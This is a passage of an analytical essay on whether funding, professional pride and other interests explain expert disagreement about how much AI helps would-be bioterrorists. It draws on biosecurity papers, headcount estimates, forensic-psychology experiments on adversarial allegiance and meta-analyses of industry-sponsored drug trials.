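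The dispute is a precedent for the accusation, but it doesn't show that self-interest led virologists to the wrong answer. Nobody has established where Covid came from, and nobody can run a trial to find out how often altered viruses would start pandemics.

The comparison is also weak because virologists don't create the danger from AI. Those who said that gain-of-function research was safe were defending their own experiments, whereas a virologist who says that chatbots are little use to terrorists is mostly defending someone else's product. Saying the opposite might benefit the virologist more, by supporting an application for a biodefence grant. Virologists who want to publish freely do have a stake in the question, though, because publishing a paper becomes more dangerous if AI can turn it into instructions that a beginner can follow. The interest is stronger for biologists who build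 AI models trained on genetic data, because rules about those models and data would apply directly to them. One of the anonymous experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours worried that rules with too broad a scope "could stifle non-risky scientific progress". That is a fair point about policy, but a biologist with something to lose would also be expected to make it.

Uplift is easier to test than the risk of a laboratory leak because researchers can run trials. A biologist's hopes matter less once trials exist, although those hopes may still affect which trials the biologist finds convincing.

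### Professional pride

The sceptics' main argument about biology is that bench skill is hard to acquire and that a machine can't pass it on. People who have that skill may find the argument flattering. In 2025 the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety challenged this argument directly with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that several AI models outperformed most of the human virology experts.

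Choosing the right option on a screen isn't the same as keeping a cell culture alive, and an expert might say so whether or not their pride was hurt. Changes in a sceptic's argument over time can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a virologist says at first that chatbots get facts wrong, then that facts aren't enough, and finally that troubleshooting advice is no substitute for hands-on skill. The virologist may be unfairly raising the standard as the models improve, or may be correctly identifying the obstacle that remains. It would help to know whether the virologist had named that last obstacle before the models overcame the earlier ones.

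Fifty-seven virologists helped to develop the test, which suggests that their profession was not determined to deny that a machine could match them. The two organisations that made the test also had an interest, since both work on the dangers of AI and have taken money from Open Philanthropy.

In computer security, the same suspicion would apply to penetration testers, who are paid to break into their clients' systems. If a model can take over a simulated company network for $168 of computing, as OpenAI's did in December, the testers' fees look hard to justify. In *Mythical Threats*, Lusthaus (2026) describes two camps in the argument over Anthropic's Mythos, the "hype merchants" and the sceptics, some of whom called the news a "nothingburger". Lusthaus notes that the first camp includes AI companies and their advocates, but doesn't attribute a motive to the sceptics.

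It is reasonable to suspect that pride led some people to doubt Mythos, but a guess about a profession isn't evidence about any one of its members. Pride is also a poor predictor of what experts say about the risk. Fear of AI attacks has enlarged many security budgets, so practitioners who care about income have reason to talk the threat up. And Schneier, whose standing rests on expertise as much as anyone's, has argued that AI now lets untrained people do what only experts could do before.

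### Companies that give their models away, and their investors

Developers that publish their models' weights can't block suspicious questions or take the models back, so rules about misuse are hardest on them. Liability for misuse might also make open release impossible to insure. Open-model companies and their investors therefore have a financial reason to hope that uplift is small. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, has worked in venture capital.

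Some investors are open about their outlook. *Bio defenseless*, from a venture capital firm's newsletter, Air Street Press, said the firm was "highly optimistic" about AI in science before it discussed biological misuse. It also mentioned the work of "our friends at Profluent", a company that designs gene-editing enzymes with AI. The disclosure doesn't show whether the newsletter's judgement is right, but it lets readers take the firm's outlook into account.

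Opponents of regulation have also overstated weak evidence. In April 2024 ITIF, a technology policy institute, argued in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* that early proposals to regulate AI had been premature. It relied partly on a RAND trial, quoting a conclusion that current language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. But the trial had only 45 participants, and RAND presented its findings as exploratory. A small trial can fail to detect a difference that exists. 1a3orn found the same sort of mistake in the alarming papers, where people treated a tentative result as firm when they needed it for policy.

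AI executives have also asked for rules that would fall on another industry. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, signed a letter asking lawmakers to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* observes that the letter's main demand has nothing to do with AI. Such a policy could be both convenient for AI companies and correct. A cynic could say that the executives were shifting attention to somebody else, but one of the experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed also thought that screening DNA orders might work better than regulating AI, especially for open models that nobody can recall.

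### *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*

The suspicion about open-model companies is easiest to examine in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025). They reviewed the published research and concluded that the language models and biological AI tools of the time did not "pose an immediate risk".

Four of the thirteen authors worked for AI developers. Aidan Peppin, Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker were at Cohere or its research arm, and Marie Pellat was at Mistral. Both companies sell general-purpose language models and have published the weights of some of them. The other nine authors were at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society. The paper lists all the affiliations under the authors' names. Peppin (2024) posted the first version in December 2024, and a revision a month later corrected some of the affiliations.

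Two of the paper's positions would suit Cohere and Mistral. It recommends that researchers concentrate on models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", which would move scrutiny away from what the two companies sell. It also criticises laws that single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, as the EU's AI Act does.

The arguments have to be judged separately. Peppin and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages in which someone forms a harmful intention, develops a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, grows and tests it, and finally releases it. A chatbot that supplies information helps mainly near the start. They found no published study that connected better information to success at the later stages, so they thought the overall danger might stay low even if chatbots made planning easier.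 Their argument is a good reason to want better studies, but as an estimate of the danger it has the same weakness as 1a3orn's 99.9 percent, because the chances of passing each stage multiply.

They then compared four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One was the student exercise that 1a3orn had criticised, which had no search-only group. RAND's trial and one by OpenAI with 100 participants both found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but hadn't published enough detail to judge whether the difference was significant. The heading of the comparison table nevertheless says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase. The table doesn't support that claim for Anthropic's study, and the error makes the evidence look more reassuring than it is.

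The paper says that by some estimates the necessary skills and materials are "limited to only 30,000 people globally". This framing makes the number sound small, but someone worried about pandemics would find it frighteningly large. One of the paper's two sources for the figure is Senate testimony by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, and the title of his testimony warns about the spread of "agents as lethal as nuclear devices".

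On biological AI tools, the authors pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was still a poor substitute for laboratory measurements in some kinds of drug design. They argued that if such tools worked poorly for their intended purpose, criminals would struggle with them too. They also expected progress to be slow and uneven, because good biological data are expensive to produce and often privately owned.

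The paper soon became outdated. Its final version, published in June 2025, already mentioned OpenAI's statement that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. *How to solve AI biosecurity* uses the paper's conclusion to illustrate how fast things have changed since. The authors had been careful, though, to call the danger "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and they wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

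The paper's summary of the published evidence was mostly fair for its date. Its advice to look away from general-purpose models has held up least well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards against biological misuse to such models in 2025. That advice was also what most suited Cohere and Mistral, as the charge would predict. But nine of the paper's authors held no post at either company, and the authors thanked Richard Moulange, who works on preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, for comments. 1a3orn had reached similar conclusions about the evidence a year earlier. The thin evidence of 2024 seems enough to explain the paper's conclusions without the interests of the four company authors.

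### Biologists who asked for limits

If biologists doubted uplift mainly to protect their freedom, we would expect few to volunteer for restrictions. But in 2024 more than 150 biologists who use AI to design proteins signed ten voluntary commitments, which *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* summarises. They promised to evaluate the risks of their models and to avoid research likely to enable harm. According to The Decoder, they also accepted that access to an AI system might have to be restricted if it posed unresolved risks. However, they gave up little freedom by signing, because nobody could enforce the pledge and it placed the main checkpoint at the companies that make DNA.

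The team behind Evo 2, an open model that can design genomes, gave up more. Euronews (2026) reports that in February 2025 the team announced it had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to "preempt" the model's use for bioweapons. As a result, the model performed poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Within a month, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

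That failure strengthens the case for controlling the data themselves. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general statement, written after a 2025 biotechnology conference, that called for data access controls among other measures. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* wrongly reported that they had endorsed the detailed proposal. That proposal had twelve authors, four of whom had joined the earlier statement.

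*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version with five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model what makes a virus from a pandemic-prone family spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Approved researchers could still work with the most sensitive data, but only inside secure computing systems that prevent them from copying it out.

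The charge is hardest to sustain against Michael Imperiale. He is a virologist, a prominent defender of gain-of-function research and one of the four editors-in-chief who signed *Virology under the Microscope* (2023). He also helped lead the group that wrote the 2025 statement on AI, and he is an author of the February 2026 proposal. Someone who only wanted to keep regulators away from virology would not have done that. His two positions are consistent if he thinks experts should write the rules, a view that the 2023 statement expressed and its critics objected to.

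Support for these controls is only partly a statement against interest. Some supporters would not be restricted, such as Yassif, who signed the 2025 statement and works on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. Several of the 2026 proposal's authors work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose expertise would be in greater demand. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most dangerous data would make it safer to release models openly, which might benefit model builders. People can also support the controls without believing that chatbots are dangerous. Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, told Axios that the concern wasn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

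Biologists can also question such controls for reasons other than self-protection. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praised the proposal but asked how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when researchers needed to share data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues had expected this problem and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, though someone would have to recognise the outbreak first.

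Doubt can also come from people who would gain from alarm. Stephen Turner spent about 15 years in and around biodefence and is now building a research programme on AI and biosecurity at the University of Virginia. Such a programme would be easier to fund if everyone took the usual tests of AI models at face value. Yet Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far those tests fall short of measuring real-world danger.

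## The view that the experts would disagree without the money

Biosecurity experts disagreed about the threat of biological weapons long before chatbots could answer questions about it. *What Rough Beast*, a paper on synthetic biology written soon after a US commission's 2008 report on terrorism, described broad agreement that biotechnology would make biological weapons more dangerous, but "heated debate" about how dangerous they already were. In 2015 the think tank that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a survey of 59 people with relevant backgrounds. Their estimates of the chance of a large biological attack within ten years ranged from 1 to 100 percent, and those with a background in biology gave lower figures.

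Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant to the centre came two years after the survey, so it can't have caused that spread of opinion. The field already had money then, mostly from a US government alarmed by the anthrax letters of 2001. The old disagreements are therefore good evidence that today's donors didn't cause the whole split, but they don't show what experts would think if nobody paid them.

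### Funding that follows belief

The simplest innocent explanation is selection, in which a donor finds people who are already alarmed and pays for more of the same work. The Johns Hopkins grant fits this well. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the centre dated from 1998 and in 2005 ran an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. Its staff were therefore worried about bioterrorism long before the grant. Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for a $2.5 million gift to RAND, saying in *RAND Corporation* (2024) that Jason Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it.

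Belief may explain why the Johns Hopkins centre got its grant, but the money probably influenced what its staff studied next. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy noted that the centre gave global catastrophes a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. The centre planned to spend about a third of its funds and staff time on them, and the two organisations would discuss which projects should come first. The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, in a budget that Open Philanthropy expected to reach about $8 million.

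Open Philanthropy also thought that relying on government contracts had limited the centre's independence, and that its own grant would allow "more candid policy recommendations". If government money can make a think tank less candid, a foundation's money presumably can too. The grant was mostly unrestricted, which helps, but an organisation that gets two-thirds of its budget from one donor will want to keep that donor.

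### Secret evidence and shared evidence

Experts have also seen different evidence. In the first part of 80,000 Hours' interview series, Franz and Alexanian report the views of 14 anonymous experts on common mistakes in biosecurity. One, who thought the barriers to making a biological weapon were fairly low, said that much of the published writing on these weapons was wrong and hard to correct because "a lot of it is classified". Another, who thought people exaggerate the threat, also relied on unpublished information, saying that the process of turning a pathogen into a weapon would not necessarily appear in the open literature.

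People who hold different parts of the evidence may seldom share it with each other. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* found that intelligence analysts working on biological threats had "only limited and ad hoc relationships with science advisers". An analyst may know which groups want a weapon but not how often cell cultures die, and a biologist may know the reverse. They could reach very different estimates even if neither had anything to gain.

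However, secrecy is a convenient explanation because anyone can appeal to it, as biosecurity researchers do when they withhold hazardous information. If secrecy were the main cause of the disagreement, experts with the same security clearance should mostly agree, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

Experts also disagree about evidence that everyone has seen. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera blames the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack on a lack of hands-on experience with the particular steps involved. The Japanese cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, but the attack harmed nobody. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay slightly exaggerated the skill required, and that the cult was a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. One failed attack is too little evidence to show which of them is right.

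### Different questions about the same weapon

Experts could also disagree because of the different starting points Olvera describes. AI researchers ask what AI could add to building a weapon, while practitioners ask what has stopped attackers so far. Much of the practitioners' answer has nothing to do with knowledge. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't easily protect their own side without giving the plan away. A bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. AI also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it might help with biological attacks without making them the attacker's best choice.

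One of Franz and Alexanian's experts gave estimates that show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. The expert thought that finding out the steps for making a weapon might take 10 hours with Google and one hour with ChatGPT, and that the rest of the process would take months or years. If the rest takes two years of full-time work, or about 4,000 hours, saving those nine hours cuts the research time by 90 percent and the whole project by about 0.2 percent. Neither percentage measures how many more people would succeed, which depends on how many would otherwise have given up at the start.

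Two RAND publications differ in much the same way. RAND (2024) concluded from its trial of attack planning that the models' worrying answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". A year later, Brent and McKelvey asked whether models could guide a motivated user towards a weapon, and concluded that they already could. The models had improved in the meantime, but both conclusions could be true even of the same model, because it could guide a user well while adding little to what that user could find online. Both publications came from RAND and had a large donor in common, so that donor's preferences are a poor explanation for the difference.

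Some disagreement remains even once the questions are clear. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) accepts that disgust and the danger of infecting one's own side deter rational actors, but argues that AI and synthetic biology have lowered the knowledge barrier in ways that bypass restraints on states. If that is right, the rarity of past attacks is a weaker guide to the future. Even the most sceptical practitioners Olvera interviewed partly conceded the point, since they expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make bench skill easier to transfer. They would have had little reason to name a development that might overturn their conclusion if they only wanted to protect it.

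### How Sharkey and Montague came to differ

Matt Sharkey and Michael Montague, who gave very different estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes, also explained their methods to Olvera. Each started with a large group and kept only a fraction of it at each step.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 100,000 life-science faculty and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry |
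| Have the basic laboratory skill | 3 in 4 | No separate cut |
| Have the right equipment | 20 to 30 percent | 1 in 10 |
| Know the method or could work it out | 1 in 3 | 1 in 10 |
| Could work unsupervised for hundreds of days | No cut | 1 in 100 |
| Result of multiplying | 5,000 to 7,500 | 40 to 70 |

Olvera gives Sharkey's result as 6,000 to 10,000, apparently because the equipment fraction was applied to all 100,000 people instead of the 75,000 with the basic skill. This error is small compared with the gap between Sharkey's and Montague's estimates, which is roughly 70-fold to 190-fold on the figures in the table. The gap is larger in a fairer comparison, because Montague's group already included industry and Sharkey thought that adding the private sector could raise his own figure by 1.5 to 3 times. On the published numbers, that would make Sharkey's estimate 9,000 to 30,000, or about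 130 to 750 times Montague's.

Nearly all of this gap comes from Montague's assumption about supervision. Without that cut, his estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's 5,000 to 7,500 for universities alone. Applying the same cut to Sharkey's estimate would reduce it to between 50 and 75. If both estimates include industry, removing the cut leaves a gap of less than eightfold.

Olvera reports that the two disagreed about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person using the laboratory at night. In the arithmetic, knowledge of the method accounts for a factor of about three and supervision for a factor of 100. These disagreements are probably connected, because a harder step takes longer and a longer project is harder to hide.

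Both calculations also treat the fractions as independent, which they may not be. If everyone who knows the method works in a laboratory that owns the equipment, then two of Montague's cuts remove the same people, and his answer rises to between 400 and 700.

Neither man was estimating AI uplift, but their assumptions imply different amounts of it. A perfect AI tutor could teach the method to everyone who met the other conditions, though it would not help someone whose colleagues would notice the work. It would multiply Montague's figure by ten and Sharkey's by only three. Montague, whose count is much lower, would therefore have to accept the larger proportional uplift, although it would amount to a few hundred extra people, compared with at least 10,000 on Sharkey's assumptions.

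Funding is a poor explanation for the gap. Sharkey works at RAND, which received $14 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity work, but there is no sign that this money paid for his estimate, a rough calculation for another organisation's essay. Montague's connection to the same funder was more direct. He wrote *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) while at the Johns Hopkins centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy grants supported the work. The paper argued that only well-resourced groups acting deliberately could develop an engineered agent with very high consequences, and that policies limiting access to biotechnology do damage.

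If Open Philanthropy's money pushes experts towards alarm, it had little effect on Montague. He might have been even more sceptical without it, but a donor the two men share can't easily explain why one estimate is more than a hundred times the other. By the time of Olvera's essay he had moved to the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, a laboratory in Los Angeles. The institute's backer, Quantum Biology DAO, pays for research on quantum effects in living things and has no obvious stake in how frightening bioweapons are.

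Olvera's publisher, the Golden Gate Institute for AI, has a different donor. The Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc* lists a three-year grant of $450,000 for the institute's work on the challenges of powerful AI. That grant gives the institute no obvious reason to publish a reassuring series. Olvera also adopted the higher of the two headcounts as her rough estimate, so her reassurance didn't depend on Montague being right.

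### What experts said without their names

An anonymous expert can publicly contradict a donor without risking the next grant. If fear of donors were keeping the two camps apart, anonymity should bring them closer together. It didn't in the anonymous interviews by 80,000 Hours. Of the twelve experts whose answers on AI appeared, four doubted that chatbots added much or thought the alarm was overdone. Two of those four still said that AI tools built for biology had changed their priorities, so the experts also disagreed about which kind of AI to worry about.

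Experts disagreed more sharply in the interviews that Franz and Alexanian presented. The expert who compared Google with ChatGPT said that talk of chatbots creating weapon makers "drives me berserk". Another thought that a determined individual or small group could already produce and deliver some biological weapons fairly easily. This expert distrusted a book based on interviews with former Soviet weapon scientists, because it was natural "that they would exaggerate their craft". So anonymous experts also attributed their opponents' views to self-interest, in this case professional pride.

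Some of the criticism was aimed at the effective altruism community, to which some of the interviewees belonged. One expert complained of groupthink among its biosecurity specialists, and another said that people in the community tended to "form the bottom line first" when judging risky research. Anonymity may have made these experts more candid.

The full range of expert opinion may be wider than the interviews suggest. 80,000 Hours ranks catastrophic pandemics among the world's most pressing problems, has advised many readers to work on them, and has its own donors. It chose experts it considered trustworthy and established, including some who make grants for foundations. Biologists who think the whole subject is overblown were probably less likely to be chosen.

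Anonymity also has no effect on a bias the expert hasn't noticed. The interviews are therefore evidence against the idea that experts are mostly saying what donors want to hear, but not against motivated reasoning. Comparing what the same people say on and off the record would better test the first idea.

### Interests that shape the assumptions

Critics can accept all of this and still think that interests matter, because an interest may affect which assumptions feel natural. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes such a shift. Enthusiasts presented synthetic biology as a form of engineering, which would make it easier for outsiders to use. When discussion turned to weapons, people softened this picture by pointing out that engineering also depends on skill and large facilities. Both descriptions are partly true, so nobody had to lie, but the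 first helps to promote the field and the second helps to reassure regulators.

Something similar could lie behind Montague's 1 in 100. According to Think Global Health's *Michael Montague*, he belonged to the first group to produce a bacterium run by a fully synthetic genome. Someone with that experience may find it obvious that such projects take a long time and that colleagues notice them, while someone whose job is to look for threats may find it just as obvious that a patient insider would go undetected. An outsider can't tell whether the assumption came from experience or from the job. However, the fraction is a fact about laboratories, so a survey of their managers or a check of door records could narrow it down without anyone having to judge motives.

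To separate selection from a funding effect, researchers would need the same person's views before and after a grant or a change of job. Suppose 100 experts estimate the same risk before applying for a grant, half of them get it, and all 100 answer again three years later. If the winners started at 10 percent and the losers at 5 percent, and neither group moved, the donor chose people who were already worried. If both groups started at 5 percent and only the winners rose to 10, the grant probably had an effect. The comparison needs the losers because AI improves quickly and everyone's estimate might have risen anyway. Even then, the winners may have changed their minds because of what they learned in three years of paid research. Experiments that assign funders at random can rule out selection, but they need people willing to accept a randomly chosen funder.

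The Johns Hopkins centre would be a good place to test this, since its main source of money changed in 2017. If its staff wrote more papers on global catastrophes after that, it would show only that they had changed subject, as the grant intended. It would be more suspicious if they raised their estimates of a danger they had already assessed before 2017. People who change jobs could also be studied, and one expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours knew several who had left biosecurity for AI within a year. For now, Montague comes closest to a before-and-after record. He was sceptical in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's support and again in his later estimate for Olvera, but he was answering a different question the second time and is only one person.

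## What medicine and the courts show about money and expert judgement

One group of researchers has deceived experts about who hired them, so that the supposed client could be assigned at random. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini had noticed that in American court cases about sex offenders, prosecution experts tended to give the same offender higher risk scores than defence experts did, on tests where experts outside court usually agree. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes two possible causes. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way (selection), or experts may drift towards whichever side hires them (adversarial allegiance). Court records can't separate the two, so Murrie and Boccaccini ran an experiment, which they published with two colleagues in 2013.

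### The same files for two employers

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two common tests in return for doing some paid consulting. One test, the PCL-R, scores psychopathy out of 40 and requires judgements such as whether an offender is superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, estimates the risk of reoffending and requires less judgement. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training, and 108 returned three weeks later to score case files for up to $400.

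Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and that the offenders it brought to trial were more likely than most to reoffend. He told the other half that he worked for the defence and that not every sex offender was a high risk. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow. Everyone then scored files from the same set of four old cases. Four people guessed that they were being tricked, and the researchers discarded their scores.

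In the three main cases, prosecution experts scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defence experts did. The fourth offender scored too low for the sides to differ much. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, gives the largest standardised difference as 0.85, which means the gap between the two sides' averages was 85 percent of the typical spread of scores within a side. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the hiring side made no difference. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R and was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

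The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were facing each other in court. In 29 percent of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary measurement error should produce less than 3 percent of the time. That benchmark is probably too low, because it assumes that experts agree as closely as scorers do in research settings. These experts disagreed widely even with others on their own side, so some of the large gaps would have appeared even if no expert had favoured the side that hired them.

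Nobody can say how many of the experts were unaffected, because each one worked for only one side and there is no record of how they would have scored for the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed bias, and the two sides' ranges of scores overlapped heavily. In one case the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), so the lowest score came from the prosecution side. The effect was not due to a few extreme partisans, and the researchers found no trait, such as inexperience, that predicted who would be swayed.

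Random assignment rules out selection. Suppose that 40 of 100 experts are harsh scorers by temperament. If lawyers do the hiring, the prosecution may end up with 30 of them, and its experts will give higher scores even if nobody has changed their mind. If a coin flip assigns the experts, each side gets about 20 harsh scorers, and their effect cancels out when the sides are compared. Any remaining difference beyond chance must come from something that happened after the assignment.

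The size of the fee doesn't explain the difference, because both sides paid the same. The cause could have been the hope of more work, loyalty to a team, or the lawyer's speech. The speech also contained some information, since an expert who hears that prosecutors bring only the worst offenders to trial has some reason to score doubtful items higher. So the experiment shows that the side paying an expert can change what the expert concludes, but it doesn't show that the payment itself causes the change.

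In follow-up surveys, all of the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. According to the investigators' project report, available on Grantome, public-sector clinicians thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, while older clinicians suspected younger ones. Experts on AI uplift explain each other's motives in a similar way.

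Selection happens in the courts too. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in a capital case. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would do the reverse. Another 42 refused all such cases, six would work only for the court, and 140 would accept anyone's request. Experts' own choices could explain some of the partisanship in real trials, though most of these experts did not choose by side. Neal did not study how lawyers choose among experts.

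### When the employer matters less

Later experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter asked 100 experts on children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old, and varied both the side that hired them and the quality of the interview. Experts for both sides planned to testify about the interview's faults when the officer had asked badly leading questions, but when the interview was reasonably sound, they planned testimony that favoured the side that had hired them. In both cases, their ratings of the interview and of the child's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses the finding about testimony in its title.

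Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split in Germany. They gave an ambiguous case to 159 people with some training in assessing testimony, more than half of them still students. The employer did not significantly change participants' ratings of the accusation's credibility, but it did change which evidence they called most important. That difference was small, about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two earlier teams had used identical letters from a pretend employer, and only one produced any allegiance.

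Both experiments suggest that whoever pays an expert may affect what the expert chooses to talk about more than what the expert believes. That would be hard to spot in the uplift debate. An expert can accurately describe only the stage of an attack that AI makes easier, or only the stage that it doesn't, and leave the audience with quite different impressions. McAuliff and Arter's result also fits Kunda's view that strong evidence limits motivated reasoning. Experts on both sides criticised the bad interview because its faults were obvious, but few studies of uplift have been that clear.

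### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has far more data, but funders are not randomly assigned to studies. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27 percent more common in sponsored studies, so if 50 of every 100 other studies had it, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

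| Outcome | Papers combined | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) | Sponsored studies per 100, if 50 per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Too uncertain to say |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 42 |
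| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 63 |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on effectiveness, low on conclusions and very low on harms. Critics of industry can also overstate a study. The campaign group TranspariMED (2017) reported that company studies "routinely show greater efficacy and less harms", but the claim about harms goes well beyond what the four papers on harms showed, with an interval running from 0.64 to 2.93.

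Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment) and no worse on the other standard checks, so sloppy methods don't explain the pattern. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias that the usual checklists miss.

A more innocent explanation is that companies pay to test the drugs they think will work. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, rejects innocent explanations, arguing that other funders have no consistent bias, so the difference must come from industry. But a company that is good at choosing drugs would get better results than an unbiased funder without distorting the research. More skillful selection can't explain, however, why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies. That finding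 rests on only six papers, but it is the best evidence in the review that financial interest affects how results are interpreted.

Sismondo describes several ways a company can get the result it wants. It can choose a weak rival treatment, a convenient dose or a short trial, and he says Merck used most such techniques when testing its painkiller rofecoxib. It can have ghostwriters draft the article. It can also publish its successes several times and leave its failures unpublished, which made antidepressants look more effective in the journals than in the full set of trials companies had submitted to regulators. In a few cases employees have misreported the data. Companies spend roughly 70 to 75 percent of their trial budgets on contract research firms rather than on grants to independent scientists, so the sponsor usually controls the work.

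Newer figures suggest that the degree of control matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* counted 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because trials of drugs that work are cited more than trials of drugs that don't.

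### What is known about money in AI research

No comparable review exists for AI. Researchers have counted how much of the field takes industry money, but they have not tested whether the money changes its conclusions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10 percent of them. Twelve percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other disproportionately. The gap in citations may arise because companies fund better work, or work that needs computers universities can't afford.

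*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) estimates that one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, the field behind chatbots, has a conflict of interest. It takes no position on whether that is a problem.

The most detailed study is about social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and found recent ties for 49 percent. The definition of a tie is broad and includes having once written a paper with a company's employee. Editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors.

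Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave, though they did not check whether these papers reached friendlier conclusions. This balance of subjects would suit a company that wants users to get the blame, but it could also arise because platforms are more willing to help with some experiments than with others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint about biosecurity assessments likewise concerns what they leave out.

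### Disclosure and its side effects

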